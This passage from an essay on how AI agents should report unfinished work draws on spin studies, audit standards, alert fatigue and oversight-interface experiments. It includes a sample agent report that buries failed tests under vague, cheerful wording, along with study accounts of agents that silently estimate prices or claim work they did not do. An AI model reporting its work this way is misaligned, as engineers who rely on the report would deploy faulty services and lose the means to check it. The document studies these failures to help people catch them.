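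Some evidence from programmers supports asking for decisions. A pull request is a proposal to add a change to a shared program, with a description for the people who review it. In *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (2026), a study of 80,000 pull requests, the best predictor of whether reviewers engaged and accepted the change, out of eight elements a description might contain, was a statement of the kind of feedback the author wanted. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026), reviewers responded faster to agents' pull requests when the descriptions had more structure. Both studies are observational, and people who write good descriptions may also write good code. Reviewers who respond quickly also aren't necessarily reviewing carefully.

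### Hard cases

Even when an agent completes all 36 steps of the payment job, everything passes, and there are no decisions to report, the report must include the counts. If it only said "Done", a reader couldn't tell whether it left something out. "All 12 services upgraded, all 12 test runs passed, all 12 owners messaged" takes only a few seconds to read, and a missing count is easier to notice than a missing sentence.

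In the opposite case, where a job goes badly wrong, 40 of 120 services might fail their tests for 40 different reasons. One 20-word sentence for each would come to 800 words. At first, the reader probably only has to decide whether to stop the upgrade. The first layer can give the total number of failures, describe the few with the worst consequences and leave the rest to the table. It needs the total because the fault-tree experiments suggest that people who see only part of a list of problems underestimate the whole.

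A small job can need a report longer than the work itself. Suppose an agent changes one line of the payouts service and can't run the tests because the test server is down. It can describe the edit in five words, but it needs three more sentences to explain that the line controls how much people get paid, that nobody has tested the change, and that the change is already live. All of this belongs in the first layer.

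In an audit, the reader may care about the actions themselves. Someone who commissions a security review of 100 files wants to know which ones the agent opened. The rule still works if reading each file counts as a step in the request. The report then needs a count ("75 of 100 files read") and a description of what the agent didn't read, with the list of filenames in the second layer.

Readers also differ in what they need. In *I Need to Find That One Chart* (2026), six of ten people who work with data changed the length of AI-written summaries to suit their audience, and one found that a very short version didn't give the audience enough information. An engineer taking over the online shop may want to know how the upgrade was done, while the person who assigned it only wants to know what to deploy. Giving the new engineer the second layer makes more sense than lengthening the report for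 everyone.

The rule is hardest to apply when reports pass through several agents. If 12 subagents each write a good report and a coordinating agent condenses them into one, the refunds failure can disappear in the same way as the warning about the foam. The coordinating agent can compress the account of finished work, but it should list every unfinished item or add it to a total. Software can check this by comparing the number of unfinished items in the subagents' tables with the number in the final one.

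In all of these cases, someone has to judge which gaps are material, and an agent may judge badly. When it isn't clear whether a gap matters, the harm a mistake could do is a reasonable guide to where to report it. An unnecessary sentence wastes five seconds, so a gap that might matter belongs in the first layer if it's in a service that pays people, but can go in the second if it's in a prototype.

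### If nobody opens the second layer

One objection to two layers is that readers will never look at the second, and some evidence supports this. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that investors downloaded the average company's annual report from the regulator's website only 28.4 times immediately after its publication. Some investors get the reports elsewhere, but that is still very few downloads for documents that could guide large investments. The engineers in the study by Catalan and colleagues could scroll back through the agent's work at any time, and they mostly did so before it had written any code.

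A second layer can change what the writer puts in the first. *Editorial routing shapes how computational results are qualified in AI-assisted scientific writing* (2026) had language models write up a set of calculations about water. In the routing condition, the models directed material either to the manuscript or to an accompanying repository. When limited to a sentence of at most 25 words, Claude Sonnet included a numerical qualification of the result in all 30 control sessions and in none of the 30 routing sessions. The control sentences were just as short, so the word limit alone didn't remove the qualification.

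With up to 120 words, Sonnet always kept some numerical qualification. But with routing, the number of paragraphs that summarised how the result varied between settings fell from 30 to 24. For the other six, that summary was in the repository instead. Claude Opus always included the summary in the paragraph, so the effect depends on the model. An agent with a linked table may likewise treat an untested service as already covered by the table.

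The solution is to write the first layer as if nobody will open the second. A designer can test this by imagining that the link to the second layer is broken. If a reader of the payment report would then deploy the payouts service, the warning about its tests belongs in the first layer. The version of the test program that ran can stay in the second, because a reader who can't find it misses nothing important.

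The second layer is worth having even if few people open it. The engineer may need it when a service fails a month later, a colleague may want it to dispute a status, and software can use it to check the counts in the first layer. But its existence can also make people too trusting, and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) warns that condensing an agent's work into an overview can encourage overreliance unless the details are easy to reach. An engineer with 15 seconds for the report needs "the refunds tests failed" to link directly to the test output, rather than to a 3,000-line log that includes everything.

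## Placing and wording the unfinished steps

A short report that mentions every gap can still mislead if the gaps come late or the wording plays them down.

### Two reports of one job

Suppose two more facts about the payment job. Three of the 41 tests for the refunds service failed, and the tests for invoices and payouts couldn't start because a test database rejected a saved password. An agent might report the job like this:

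> **Payment library upgrade complete**
>
> All 12 services were upgraded to the new payment library, and everything should work as before. Nine services passed all their tests.
>
> **Changes made**
>
> The library version was updated in each service's files, and the new version was confirmed after the last edit.
>
> **Environment notes**
>
> Some minor issues were seen in the refunds tests. Test runners for invoices and payouts exited during setup because the database rejected the saved password. The owners still need to be notified.

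It could also write this from the same facts:

> Refunds, payouts and invoices are not ready to deploy. For refunds, 3 of 41 tests failed, so customers may get the wrong amount back. No tests ran for payouts and invoices, because the test database rejected the saved password. I have not told any of the 12 owners about the change. Can you update the password so that I can run the payout and invoice tests? Should I message the owners now, or once all tests pass? All 12 services use the new library, and 9 pass their tests.

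The first report has 84 words and the second has 91. Both mention every gap, and nothing in the first is plainly false, so a judge like the one in OverclaimBench might well count both as admissions. But an engineer who reads only the opening is likely to deploy all 12 services if given the first report, and will hold back three if given the second.

| | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
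| First sentence | Success for all 12 services | An instruction to hold back three |
| Heading above the gaps | "Environment notes" | "Not done" |
| Denominators | "Nine services" | "9 of 12" |
| Cause | A rejected password, at the end of a long sentence | A rejected password, with a request to update it |
| Consequence | None | Customers may get the wrong refund |
| Next action | None, and no hint of who will message the owners | Two questions for the engineer |

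Stating the consequence matters most when readers don't know the code. Someone who has never seen the tests could take "3 of 41 tests failed" for a decent score, but would understand a wrong refund without explanation.

### What favourable wording does to expert readers

Medical researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results show. In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, Boutron and colleagues (2014) tested how spin affects readers. They took published cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could explain it, but whose abstracts (the summaries at the top of the articles) still ended on a favourable conclusion. They then rewrote the abstracts without the spin.

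The researchers randomly assigned 150 clinicians to read an abstract with spin and 150 to read one without. All of them had published trials, run trials or reviewed grant applications, so they knew this kind of text well. They rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. According to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, the average rating was 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without, a difference of 0.71 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). The true effect could therefore be close to zero or about twice this estimate.

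The clinicians who read the spin also rated the trial as less rigorous (4.5 against 5.1). As a group, they trusted the study less but still thought better of the treatment. They were more interested in reading the full article (5.1 against 4.3), and doing so might undo some of the harm.

The effect is modest, and neither group thought the treatment likely to help. People with less training may be easier to sway. In Boutron's later trials, reported in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, patients and carers rated treatments 1.7 to 2.3 points higher after reading news stories with spin. But they read news stories rather than abstracts, so expertise may not explain the whole difference.

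The main weakness of this evidence, when applied to agents' reports, is that the trial doesn't separate the different faults that count as spin. The examples included leaving out part of the main result, stressing a secondary one and choosing cheerful words. There is little other evidence, since only two of the 35 reports covered by the review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* looked at how spin affects readers.

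### Wording that hides a gap

Optimistic language seems to be the most common kind of spin, at least in trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* examined 71 trials and found spin in 25. Of these, 20 used optimistic language, such as calling a nonsignificant result "encouraging". The first payment report has several similar phrases.

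| Wording | What the reader still doesn't know | Plainer wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Owner notifications are still to be sent" | Who will send them | "I have told none of the 12 owners" |
| "Everything should work as before" | Whether anyone has checked | "9 of 12 services pass their tests" |
| "Some minor issues were seen" | How many tests failed, and what they cover | "3 of 41 refunds tests failed" |
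| "The refund bug is fixed" | What the agent changed, and whether it tested the change | "I changed how refunds are rounded, and have not run the tests since" |

The passive voice lets a writer leave out who does something. An engineer who reads that notifications "are still to be sent" may assume that the agent will send them, when the agent has stopped work and left them for the engineer. Including "I" or "you" in the sentence makes clear who has to send them.

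"Should work" is a prediction, and a reader can easily mistake it for a result. If an agent has a good reason for the prediction, such as a promise from the library's makers that old code will keep working, it can give that reason and add that it hasn't run a test.

Calling the three test failures "minor" is a judgment that the engineer can ignore them. An agent that has looked into the failures may be able to defend that judgment, but the engineer can only disagree if the report also describes them. Saying how many tests failed and what they covered takes no more room than the adjective.

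"The bug is fixed" is a claim about the outcome, so the agent should name the check that supports it ("fixed, and all 41 refunds tests now pass"). If the agent ran no check, it can report only that it made the edit.

Vague caution is no better than vague optimism. "Refunds may not be fully compatible with the new version" sounds humble, but it leaves out what the agent knows, which is that three tests failed.

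### Beside the result or before it

A writer must also choose whether to state a gap before the result or in the same sentence. Auditors do both. They check whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances and publish an opinion. The rules for an auditor who can't give a clean opinion are in IRBA's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, the South African regulator's copy of an international standard. The latest Irish edition, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), keeps the same three kinds of modified opinion.

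The choice between them depends on what is wrong and how far it spreads. A problem is "pervasive" if it affects many parts of the accounts, affects a large share of them, or concerns something readers need in order to understand the accounts.

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

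In a qualified opinion, the auditor writes that, "except for" a described problem, the accounts are fair. The exception is in the same sentence as the favourable opinion, so readers see both together. The auditing standard rules out the phrase "subject to" as "not sufficiently clear or forceful".

The auditor must also change the heading "Opinion" to "Qualified Opinion" and "Basis for Opinion" to "Basis for Qualified Opinion". Under the second heading, the auditor describes the problem and either gives a figure for any error in the accounts or states that this isn't practicable. If evidence was missing, the auditor explains why. Under IRBA's *Narrow Scope Amendments to ISA 700 (Revised) and ISA 260 (Revised)*, the basis section directly follows the opinion in every audit report.

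A disclaimer is the auditor's statement that they can't give an opinion at all, and it brings stricter rules for the rest of the report. The auditor may not write that they "audited" the accounts, only that they were "engaged to audit" them. They also can't normally include the usual section on key audit matters, because details of the work that did go well could make the accounts as a whole look more credible than they are.

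The refunds failure resembles an error in the accounts, and the invoices and payouts tests resemble missing evidence. Both problems affect only particular services, so the agent can use an "except for" sentence: "All 12 services use the new library, and all except refunds, payouts and invoices pass their tests." This form works best when the reader sees only one line, as on a screen with one row per job. With more room, the agent can also mention the gap in the first line, as an auditor does in the heading.

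If the test database had been down for the whole job, no service would have a test result. The report should then open with "I can't tell you whether any of the 12 services work with the new library." Listing each service's confirmed version number underneath would be accurate, but it would make the upgrade seem more credible than the evidence justifies.

These are a profession's rules, not findings about readers. Auditors are also independent of the companies they audit. An agent that writes its own report is judging its own work, and the headings can make that report clearer but not independent.

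### A fact on the next-to-last page

Under the buried facts doctrine in US courts, a company hasn't properly disclosed information to investors if the way it presents the information obscures it, even if the information is true. *Buried facts doctrine in securities regulation* (Inquirer Business, 2015) explains that a company can bury a fact by putting it in a very long document or by scattering its pieces so that a reasonable investor doesn't connect them.

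In *Blanchette v. Providence & Worcester Co* (1977), the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware applied this idea to a railroad company. Since 1844, the railroad's charter had limited the votes of large shareholders. A shareholder got one vote for each of the first 50 shares and one vote for every 20 shares after that. In July 1976 a Delaware court struck down the limits and gave every share one vote. The ruling gave the largest shareholder, the trustees of the bankrupt Penn Central railroad, about 28% of the votes.

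Within months, the managers offered shareholders stock in a new company in exchange for their railroad shares. The new company had the old voting limits. If everyone accepted, the trustees' 28% would shrink to 3%.

A summary on page 3 of the offer document wrongly described the new shares' voting rules as similar to those that then applied to the railroad. Page 51 set out the voting limits in the charter. This was literally true, since the charter still contained them, but the judge called it "highly misleading" because the limits were no longer valid. Page 7 mentioned that the court had struck down the limits, but the only statement that each of the shareholders' shares now had one vote was in a note to the accounts on the next-to-last page.

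The judge ruled that this information was buried. The company had since sent shareholders a letter with the correct voting rights, but he found that insufficient too, because the letter didn't identify the wrong statements or withdraw them. By then, investors had handed over 53% of the shares. The judge blocked the offer and added that the misstatements may have been inadvertent. (Delaware's Supreme Court later upheld the old voting limits, according to LexPlug's *Providence & Worcester Co. v. Baker*, but that doesn't change what shareholders should have been told at the time.)

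The doctrine doesn't ban footnotes. *Questions Raised on Required Clarity of Disclosures in SEC Filings* (Greco, 2017) describes a 1990 case in which a court allowed a company to disclose a lawsuit in a footnote. That court saw no clear line between buried and unburied facts, but pointed out that the railroad's note had "radically changed" the meaning of important information earlier in the document. In a 2017 case, shareholders could work out an adviser's fee only by combining a $14.025 million total in one filing with a 40% share mentioned about 100 pages into another. The court wanted such facts "in plain English in one place".

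An agent can use the same test to decide what may go in a late note. The name of the test server can go there because it doesn't change the meaning of anything above it. But the failed refunds tests change how a reader understands "everything should work as before", so adding them at the bottom isn't enough. The agent also has to change that sentence at the top.

Suppose that, during a long conversation, an agent reports that all tests pass and finds out an hour later that the payouts tests never ran. "The payouts tests need a new password" is true, but it doesn't retract the first report. If the agent instead writes "I was wrong to write that all tests pass, because the payouts tests never ran", the engineer knows which statement to discard.

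### A field that is never missing

The second payment report has a "Not done" heading. There is a good case for keeping that heading in every report, even when nothing goes under it, because readers are more likely to notice a gap where they always find an entry. The same is true of the counts for each kind of step.

Auditing has a similar practice. In one of the sample reports in the standard that IRBA publishes, the auditor has no key matters to add beyond the problem already described, and says so in that section. The standard also recommends consistent form and content in reports because consistency helps readers spot unusual circumstances.

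A required field can also falsely reassure readers. This happened when hospital doctors could select "No pending test results" without knowing what their colleagues had ordered. Software should therefore fill in the field from the status of each requested step. "Not done: 0 of 36 steps" is better than "Not done: none" because readers can compare the 36 with the request.

Readers may also learn to skip a field that is usually empty. An empty field should therefore take up a single line. A filled field should look different, and the report's first sentence should change too, so that engineers who skip the field will still see "Do not deploy refunds, payouts or invoices yet."

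### When warnings lose their force

Prominent warnings may stop working if there are too many of them. This problem occurs in hospitals, where software alerts doctors when they prescribe two drugs that can interact badly. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital went ahead with the prescription after 92.2% of 7,098 such alerts in 2020.

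Labeling an alert as serious doesn't prevent prescribers from overriding it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* looked only at "very severe" alerts at a large teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of the 38,409 alerts.

Many of these overrides were probably sensible. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides at the teaching hospital made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases, and one pair of blood thinners caused about half of the alerts. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in 11 called for action before the patient's next regular visit. Even so, the habit of overriding alerts makes an important one easier to miss.

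Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue. People may have too much work to sort the useful alerts from the rest, or they may become desensitised by seeing the same alert repeatedly. For agents' reports, the first cause would be a reason to put fewer items at the top, and the second a reason to stop repeating a warning the engineer has already dealt with.

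Warnings in reports may cause less fatigue than alerts do. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that popped up when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. An engineer who opens a report usually wants to know how the job went, so a warning there doesn't interrupt anything. Still, someone who reads 20 reports a day that all begin with "Do not deploy" will soon skim them.

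### Warnings, cautions and advisories

Aviation deals with this by limiting what counts as urgent. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2022) rule on cockpit alerts sorts every alert into one of three levels, based on how soon the crew must know about a problem and how soon they must respond.

| Level | What the crew must do | A comparable problem in the payment job |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Know at once and respond at once | The refunds service is already live and sending customers the wrong amounts |
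| Caution | Know at once and respond later | The refunds tests failed, and nobody has deployed the service yet |
| Advisory | Know, and perhaps respond later | The new library will drop one of its settings next year |

The agent in the example hasn't deployed anything, so its report contains cautions but no warnings. If it called them warnings anyway, it would have no stronger label to use when wrong refunds are going out.

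The table has no row for conditions the crew doesn't need to know about. According to the FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), a guide to the rule, these shouldn't cause an alert at all. The guide, which the FAA still lists as active, warns that false and nuisance alerts can lead a crew to ignore a real one.

The guide puts the most urgent alert first, regardless of when the problems arose. Garmin's *System Alert Messages* describes a cockpit display that groups messages by level and puts the newest first within each. If there are more than seven messages, the last line shows how many don't fit, like the total in a report on 40 failures.

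Agents can easily list unfinished steps in the order they worked, which puts the owners' messages last because they were the final step. The second payment report instead orders the steps by consequence. Refunds come first because the fault is known and would cost customers money. Payouts come before invoices because a late payment usually does more harm than a late bill. The guide also allows designers to merge alerts that follow from one problem, as the report does with the password.

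Warnings must be red, cautions amber or yellow, and advisories any colour except red or green. Green is excluded because it usually means "normal", and advisories are for conditions that aren't normal. The rule also restricts red, amber and yellow elsewhere in the cockpit so that crews don't become desensitised to them.

Many reports do the opposite and use colour to mark success. Green ticks beside 12 upgraded services are the most visible thing on the page, and a tick beside "Refunds tests run" may mean that the tests ran or that they passed. It would be better to leave finished steps plain and mark only the unfinished ones. The words have to show each step's status without the colour, because some readers can't distinguish red from green, and colour can disappear when someone pastes a report into an email. For displays with only one colour, the guide recommends position, size and shape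 instead.

Alert levels have also been tested in hospitals. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared a hospital that sorted its drug alerts by severity with one that didn't. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with sorting and 34% at the other. But according to a slide about the study, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, the 100% came from a "hard stop", an alert that prescribers couldn't override. The second most severe level is a fairer comparison, and there clinicians accepted 29% of alerts with sorting and 11% without. In another study, described in Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than milder ones.

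Levels probably help, but a label won't make people act. Where a mistake would do serious harm, a hard stop is safer than better wording. The shop's deployment software could block deployment of the refunds service until someone has either fixed the failures or confirmed in writing that they don't matter. Hard stops also work only if they are rare, because people who meet one every day will learn to type the confirmation without thinking.

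### What belongs at the top

A gap should go at the top of a report, meaning in the first sentence or the "Not done" field, if moving it there saves more than it costs. It saves something when a reader would have missed the gap lower down and then made a mistake. It costs the time to read it, and it draws some attention away from the other items at the top. As a formula, the gap belongs at the top if:

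p × L × (m₁ − m₂) > r + d

Here p is the chance that missing the gap leads to harm, and L is the size of that harm in hours of repair. The chance that the reader misses the gap is m₁ if the report mentions it lower down and m₂ if the report mentions it at the top. The reading time is r, and d is the expected harm from distracting the reader from everything else at the top.

Nobody seems to have measured these quantities for agents' reports, but invented numbers show how they interact. Suppose readers miss half of the gaps reported lower down and 5% of those at the top, and a sentence takes five seconds to read. Suppose also that each extra item makes readers one percentage point more likely to miss the others, and that missing those would waste ten hours. Then d is 1% of ten hours, or six minutes. The gap belongs at the top if p × L is more than (6 minutes + 5 seconds) ÷ 0.45, or about 14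 minutes.

That threshold comes almost entirely from the distraction rather than the reading time, so the more serious the other items are, the more a new one has to matter to be worth including. Alert fatigue raises the threshold further, because a trivial item at the top of today's report makes the reader less attentive to tomorrow's.

One of the ten finished test runs failed, so p for payouts, the chance that an untested service has a fault, is perhaps 10%. If a fault in payouts would take 20 hours to fix, p × L is two hours, far above the threshold. If four of the 12 owners would each lose an hour working out what had changed in their service, the expected loss from the missing messages is four hours, so they also belong at the top. The setting that will disappear next year might have a 5% chance of losing someone an hour, an expected loss of three minutes, so it can go further down.

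An agent that can't estimate any of this can ask whether a reader who missed the gap might do something they would later need to undo. If the action can't be undone, as with deleting customer records or sending money to the wrong account, the potential loss is so large that the gap belongs at the top of the report even when the chance of harm is small.

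## Letting the reader check the report against the record

A reader may want to check even a carefully worded report. An engineer who doubts "All 12 services upgraded" can open the action log, but the log of a long job may run to thousands of lines. Designers have tried to make checking easier by summarising the log, making it easier to search, and linking statements in the report to the entries that support them. The best test of whether this helps people find mistakes is *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, in which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report three studies with 12 participants each.

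### A ticket price the agent couldn't find

All three studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, runs code and works with files. Its screen shows the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots of the pages the agent visited.

In the first study, employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. The most common problem, which occurred in six runs, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer.

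The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this assumption. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

Participants could have found these guesses by going through the agent's work, but many complained that the text and screenshots were long and repetitive. Even those who noticed a problem didn't always follow it up. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway.

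A different kind of mistake occurred in a pizza-ordering task. One participant had added two side dishes to the order and read in the agent's running text that all three items were in the cart, but the browser showed only two. Much of the text on such a screen is the agent's description of its own work, so a reader who checks the final report against it is comparing two accounts by the same agent. The check is more reliable when it uses something the agent didn't write, such as a screenshot or the output of a test program.

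### A flowchart, a text with links, or a checklist

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter ways to present the agent's work, each linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted:

- The Flowchart showed the agent's main steps as boxes joined by arrows.
- The Citation summary was a short text that justified the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the screenshots behind them.
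- The Specification had two lists. The first gave the requirements a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. The second gave the assumptions the agent had made.

Participants received the answer to a finished task and one of these summaries, and always had access to the full account of the agent's work. They decided whether the answer was correct, incorrect, or impossible to confirm from the information they had. Each design came with two wrong answers and one right one. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to the counts below.

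| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

The Specification looks much better than the Flowchart, but the difference amounts to six judgments by a group of 12 people, eight of whom had also taken part in the first study. A bigger problem is that participants used the two designs on different tasks. The wrong answers shown with the Flowchart were a list of hikes in Yellowstone and a link to the wrong version of the dog genome. Those shown with the Specification were about gyms, and one claimed that no gym within 200 metres of a park in New York offered fitness classes before 7 a.m. Some people might doubt that answer even without a checklist, whereas few can tell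 from a link whether it leads to the right genome. Participants also spent about a third longer on the Specification tasks, which may have helped them catch more wrong answers. The study is a reason to try checklists but doesn't establish how much better they are.

### Why a sensible process reassures people

The participants' explanations are more informative than the percentages. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent had approached the task reasonably. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

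Asking whether a careful person would have taken the same steps is a natural way to judge a colleague's work, but it tests the agent's approach and not how well the agent carried it out. For the aquarium task, a flowchart might contain the steps "find ticket prices", "find pass prices" and "calculate the saving", which a careful person would also take. The "find ticket prices" box looks the same whether the agent found all the prices or made one up.

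Supporting evidence can reassure people in the same way. Another participant accepted a wrong answer because the summary showed "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". As in the fault-tree experiments, criteria people don't think of barely affect their judgment.

A requirement comes from the task, so someone can write "uses the aquarium's published youth price" before the agent starts. If the agent finds no such price, the line stays on the screen with its box unticked. One participant ranked the Specification first because it showed what the agent couldn't find. He felt the presentation of the other two summaries suggested confidence where there wasn't any.

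The list of assumptions covers choices that nobody could have written down in advance. In a similar task about museum membership, the agent assumed that the family would bring no guests. Six participants praised the assumptions, and two used them to find errors. A listed assumption also suggests an alternative, since a reader who sees "youth price estimated from the adult price" knows to look for the actual youth price.

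The Specification's weakness was that it separated the answer from the steps the agent took to reach it. Participants using it went back to the full account eight times, compared with four times for the Flowchart and twice for the Citation summary. They also wanted it to distinguish requirements the agent had found no information about from those contradicted by the information it found.

### More confident but no better at finding errors

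In the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full account of the agent's work. Each requirement had a green tick if it was met, a yellow question mark if the answer was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot.

Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one. They could use the web freely and had about five minutes per task. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. One wrong answer said that an art museum membership would save $195, when it would save $265. The researchers balanced which tasks went with which interface, so this comparison is much fairer than the one in the second study.

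| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from right answers, two of which participants had rejected with the original interface. The new interface helped participants find errors about 40 seconds sooner, but it didn't help them find more.

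People who missed an error went from roughly "moderately confident" to roughly "quite confident" that they were right, which is worrying because someone who feels sure has less reason to look again. But with only 11 missed errors per interface, the size of this effect is very uncertain, with a confidence interval that runs from almost nothing to very large. The confidence interval for the time saved includes zero.

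The ticks are one likely cause. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent had wrongly described it as met. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these wrong ticks may have raised confidence. One participant said of the check mark that the system "just seems like it's 100% confident".

A checklist's reliability therefore depends on how its boxes get ticked. In the payment job, an agent that mistakenly treats the messages to the owners as sent would tick all 12 boxes, leaving the engineer worse off than with no checklist. Mistakes are less likely if software ticks each box after finding the message in the log. The study didn't test a checklist filled in this way, so nobody knows whether it would have improved accuracy.

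Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. For example, an agent can correctly calculate the saving on aquarium passes from an invented price. Links are more useful when they lead to the inputs as well as the calculation.

### From a claim to its evidence

Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a system that connects an agent's statements to the record of its work. It runs beside a coding agent without changing it and builds a map of the session in four steps:

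1. Software saves the messages, tool calls and results in the order they occurred. It makes no judgment about what they mean, and it notes any part of the record that it can't interpret.
2. A second AI model groups the entries into small units of work, such as a command together with its output. Files, plots and code changes get units of their own.
3. The model groups these units into phases, such as inspecting the data, doing the work, checking it and reporting the result.
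4. The model links the units and phases by their relationship. One command "produces" a file, a test "checks" it, and the result "supports" a claim in the report.

A reader can then follow the links from a claim in the final report back to the work behind it and open the original entries.

The value of these links depends on the kind of claim. An action claim needs a link to the tool call that performed the action. An outcome claim needs a link to the check that confirmed the result. If a claim has neither, the display should mark it. Kim and colleagues don't divide claims in this way, and they leave the highlighting of unsupported claims to future versions, but their links are enough to build it. For the payment job, it might look like this:

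| Statement in the report | Kind of claim | Where its link leads |
|---|---|---|
| "I changed the library version in all 12 services" | Action | The 12 edits |
| "All 12 services now use the new library" | Outcome | The reading of each service's version after the last edit |
| "Nine services pass their tests" | Outcome | The output of the nine test runs |
| "Payments are as fast as before" | Outcome | Nowhere, because the agent never measured speed, so the display marks the claim |

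Tests reported as passing often cover less than the reader assumes. One of the two worked examples in *LEDGER* shows how a reader can use the map to check what they covered. An agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. The function finds a shortest path through a given series of points. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle points that don't exist, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. Its final message mentioned one passing run, but the map shows that the first run covered the main behaviour and the second covered the safeguard.

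### When a link leads to the wrong place

Kim and colleagues didn't test whether their system helps readers, and they warn that the links can be incomplete or wrong. Only the first step, saving the record, involves no interpretation. A wrong link may be worse than no link, because a reader may assume that it leads to the evidence and not open it.

Evidence supports an action only if it describes the same item in the same state, according to *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a paper on how agents justify their actions. An agent can't justify refunding a duplicate charge with the details of another charge, even if the amounts match. By the same standard, the claim "the payouts tests pass" needs a link to a run of the payouts tests made after the last edit to that service. Software can check which service was tested and when, but deciding whether a passage of text supports a claim is harder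 and usually takes a language model.

Models seem especially unreliable at recognising when evidence is missing. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) tested an agent on 2,335 claims from fact-checking collections. The agent was right 79% of the time when it labelled a claim as supported, but only 53% of the time when it labelled the evidence as missing. The claims were about science, climate and the news, and the evidence in agents' logs is often more clear-cut. But readers would soon ignore a display that marked claims as unsupported if nearly half of those marks were wrong.

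### Starting from the request

Even perfect links can't reveal an omission, because every link starts from something in the report. If "All 12 services upgraded" links to 12 successful edits, the engineer can open every link, confirm each edit, and still not know that the agent told nobody about the change. Links may even make the omission harder to notice if the evidence reassures engineers, as it did participants in the second Magentic-UI study.

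To find what is missing, the reader has to start from the request. Once the engineer's request is broken into a list of 36 items, the display can link each item to any matching log entry. The 24 upgrades and test runs all have entries, including the two runs that stopped before the first test. The 12 messages have no entries, so the display can leave a blank beside each one.

Combining the two directions separates two kinds of problem:

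- If a claim in the report has no supporting entry in the log, it may be an overclaim.
- If an unfinished item on the list has no sentence about it in the report, the report contains an omission.

The map in *LEDGER* can include links from a requirement to the work that followed, and its dashboard lets a reader check whether the work covers the request. But to find a gap, the reader has to notice a missing link in a large diagram. An empty cell in a list is easier to notice, because the rows above it show what belongs there.

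A blank is also harder to verify than a link. An engineer who sees nothing beside "tell the owner of payouts" may wonder whether the agent sent no message or the software failed to find one. The display could let the engineer open a list of every type of tool call in the log, with counts. If the list has 60 file edits, 41 searches, 14 test commands and no calls that send anything, the engineer can confirm in a few seconds that the agent sent no message.

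### Looking up facts in a long log

A better display of the log can save time even without a checklist. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) built a screen that visually separates an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results. It also has views for the time spent on each part, the files produced and the commands run. They compared this screen with a standard viewer for the same agent that arranged the same information differently.

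Eight people each answered 14 or 15 questions about one recorded session in AgentGUI and a similar number about another session in the standard viewer. They took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the standard viewer. They also got more answers right with AgentGUI (93% against 80%), although one score of 50% pulled down the average for the standard viewer. AgentGUI saved the most time, 74 seconds per question, on questions about the files the agent had produced.

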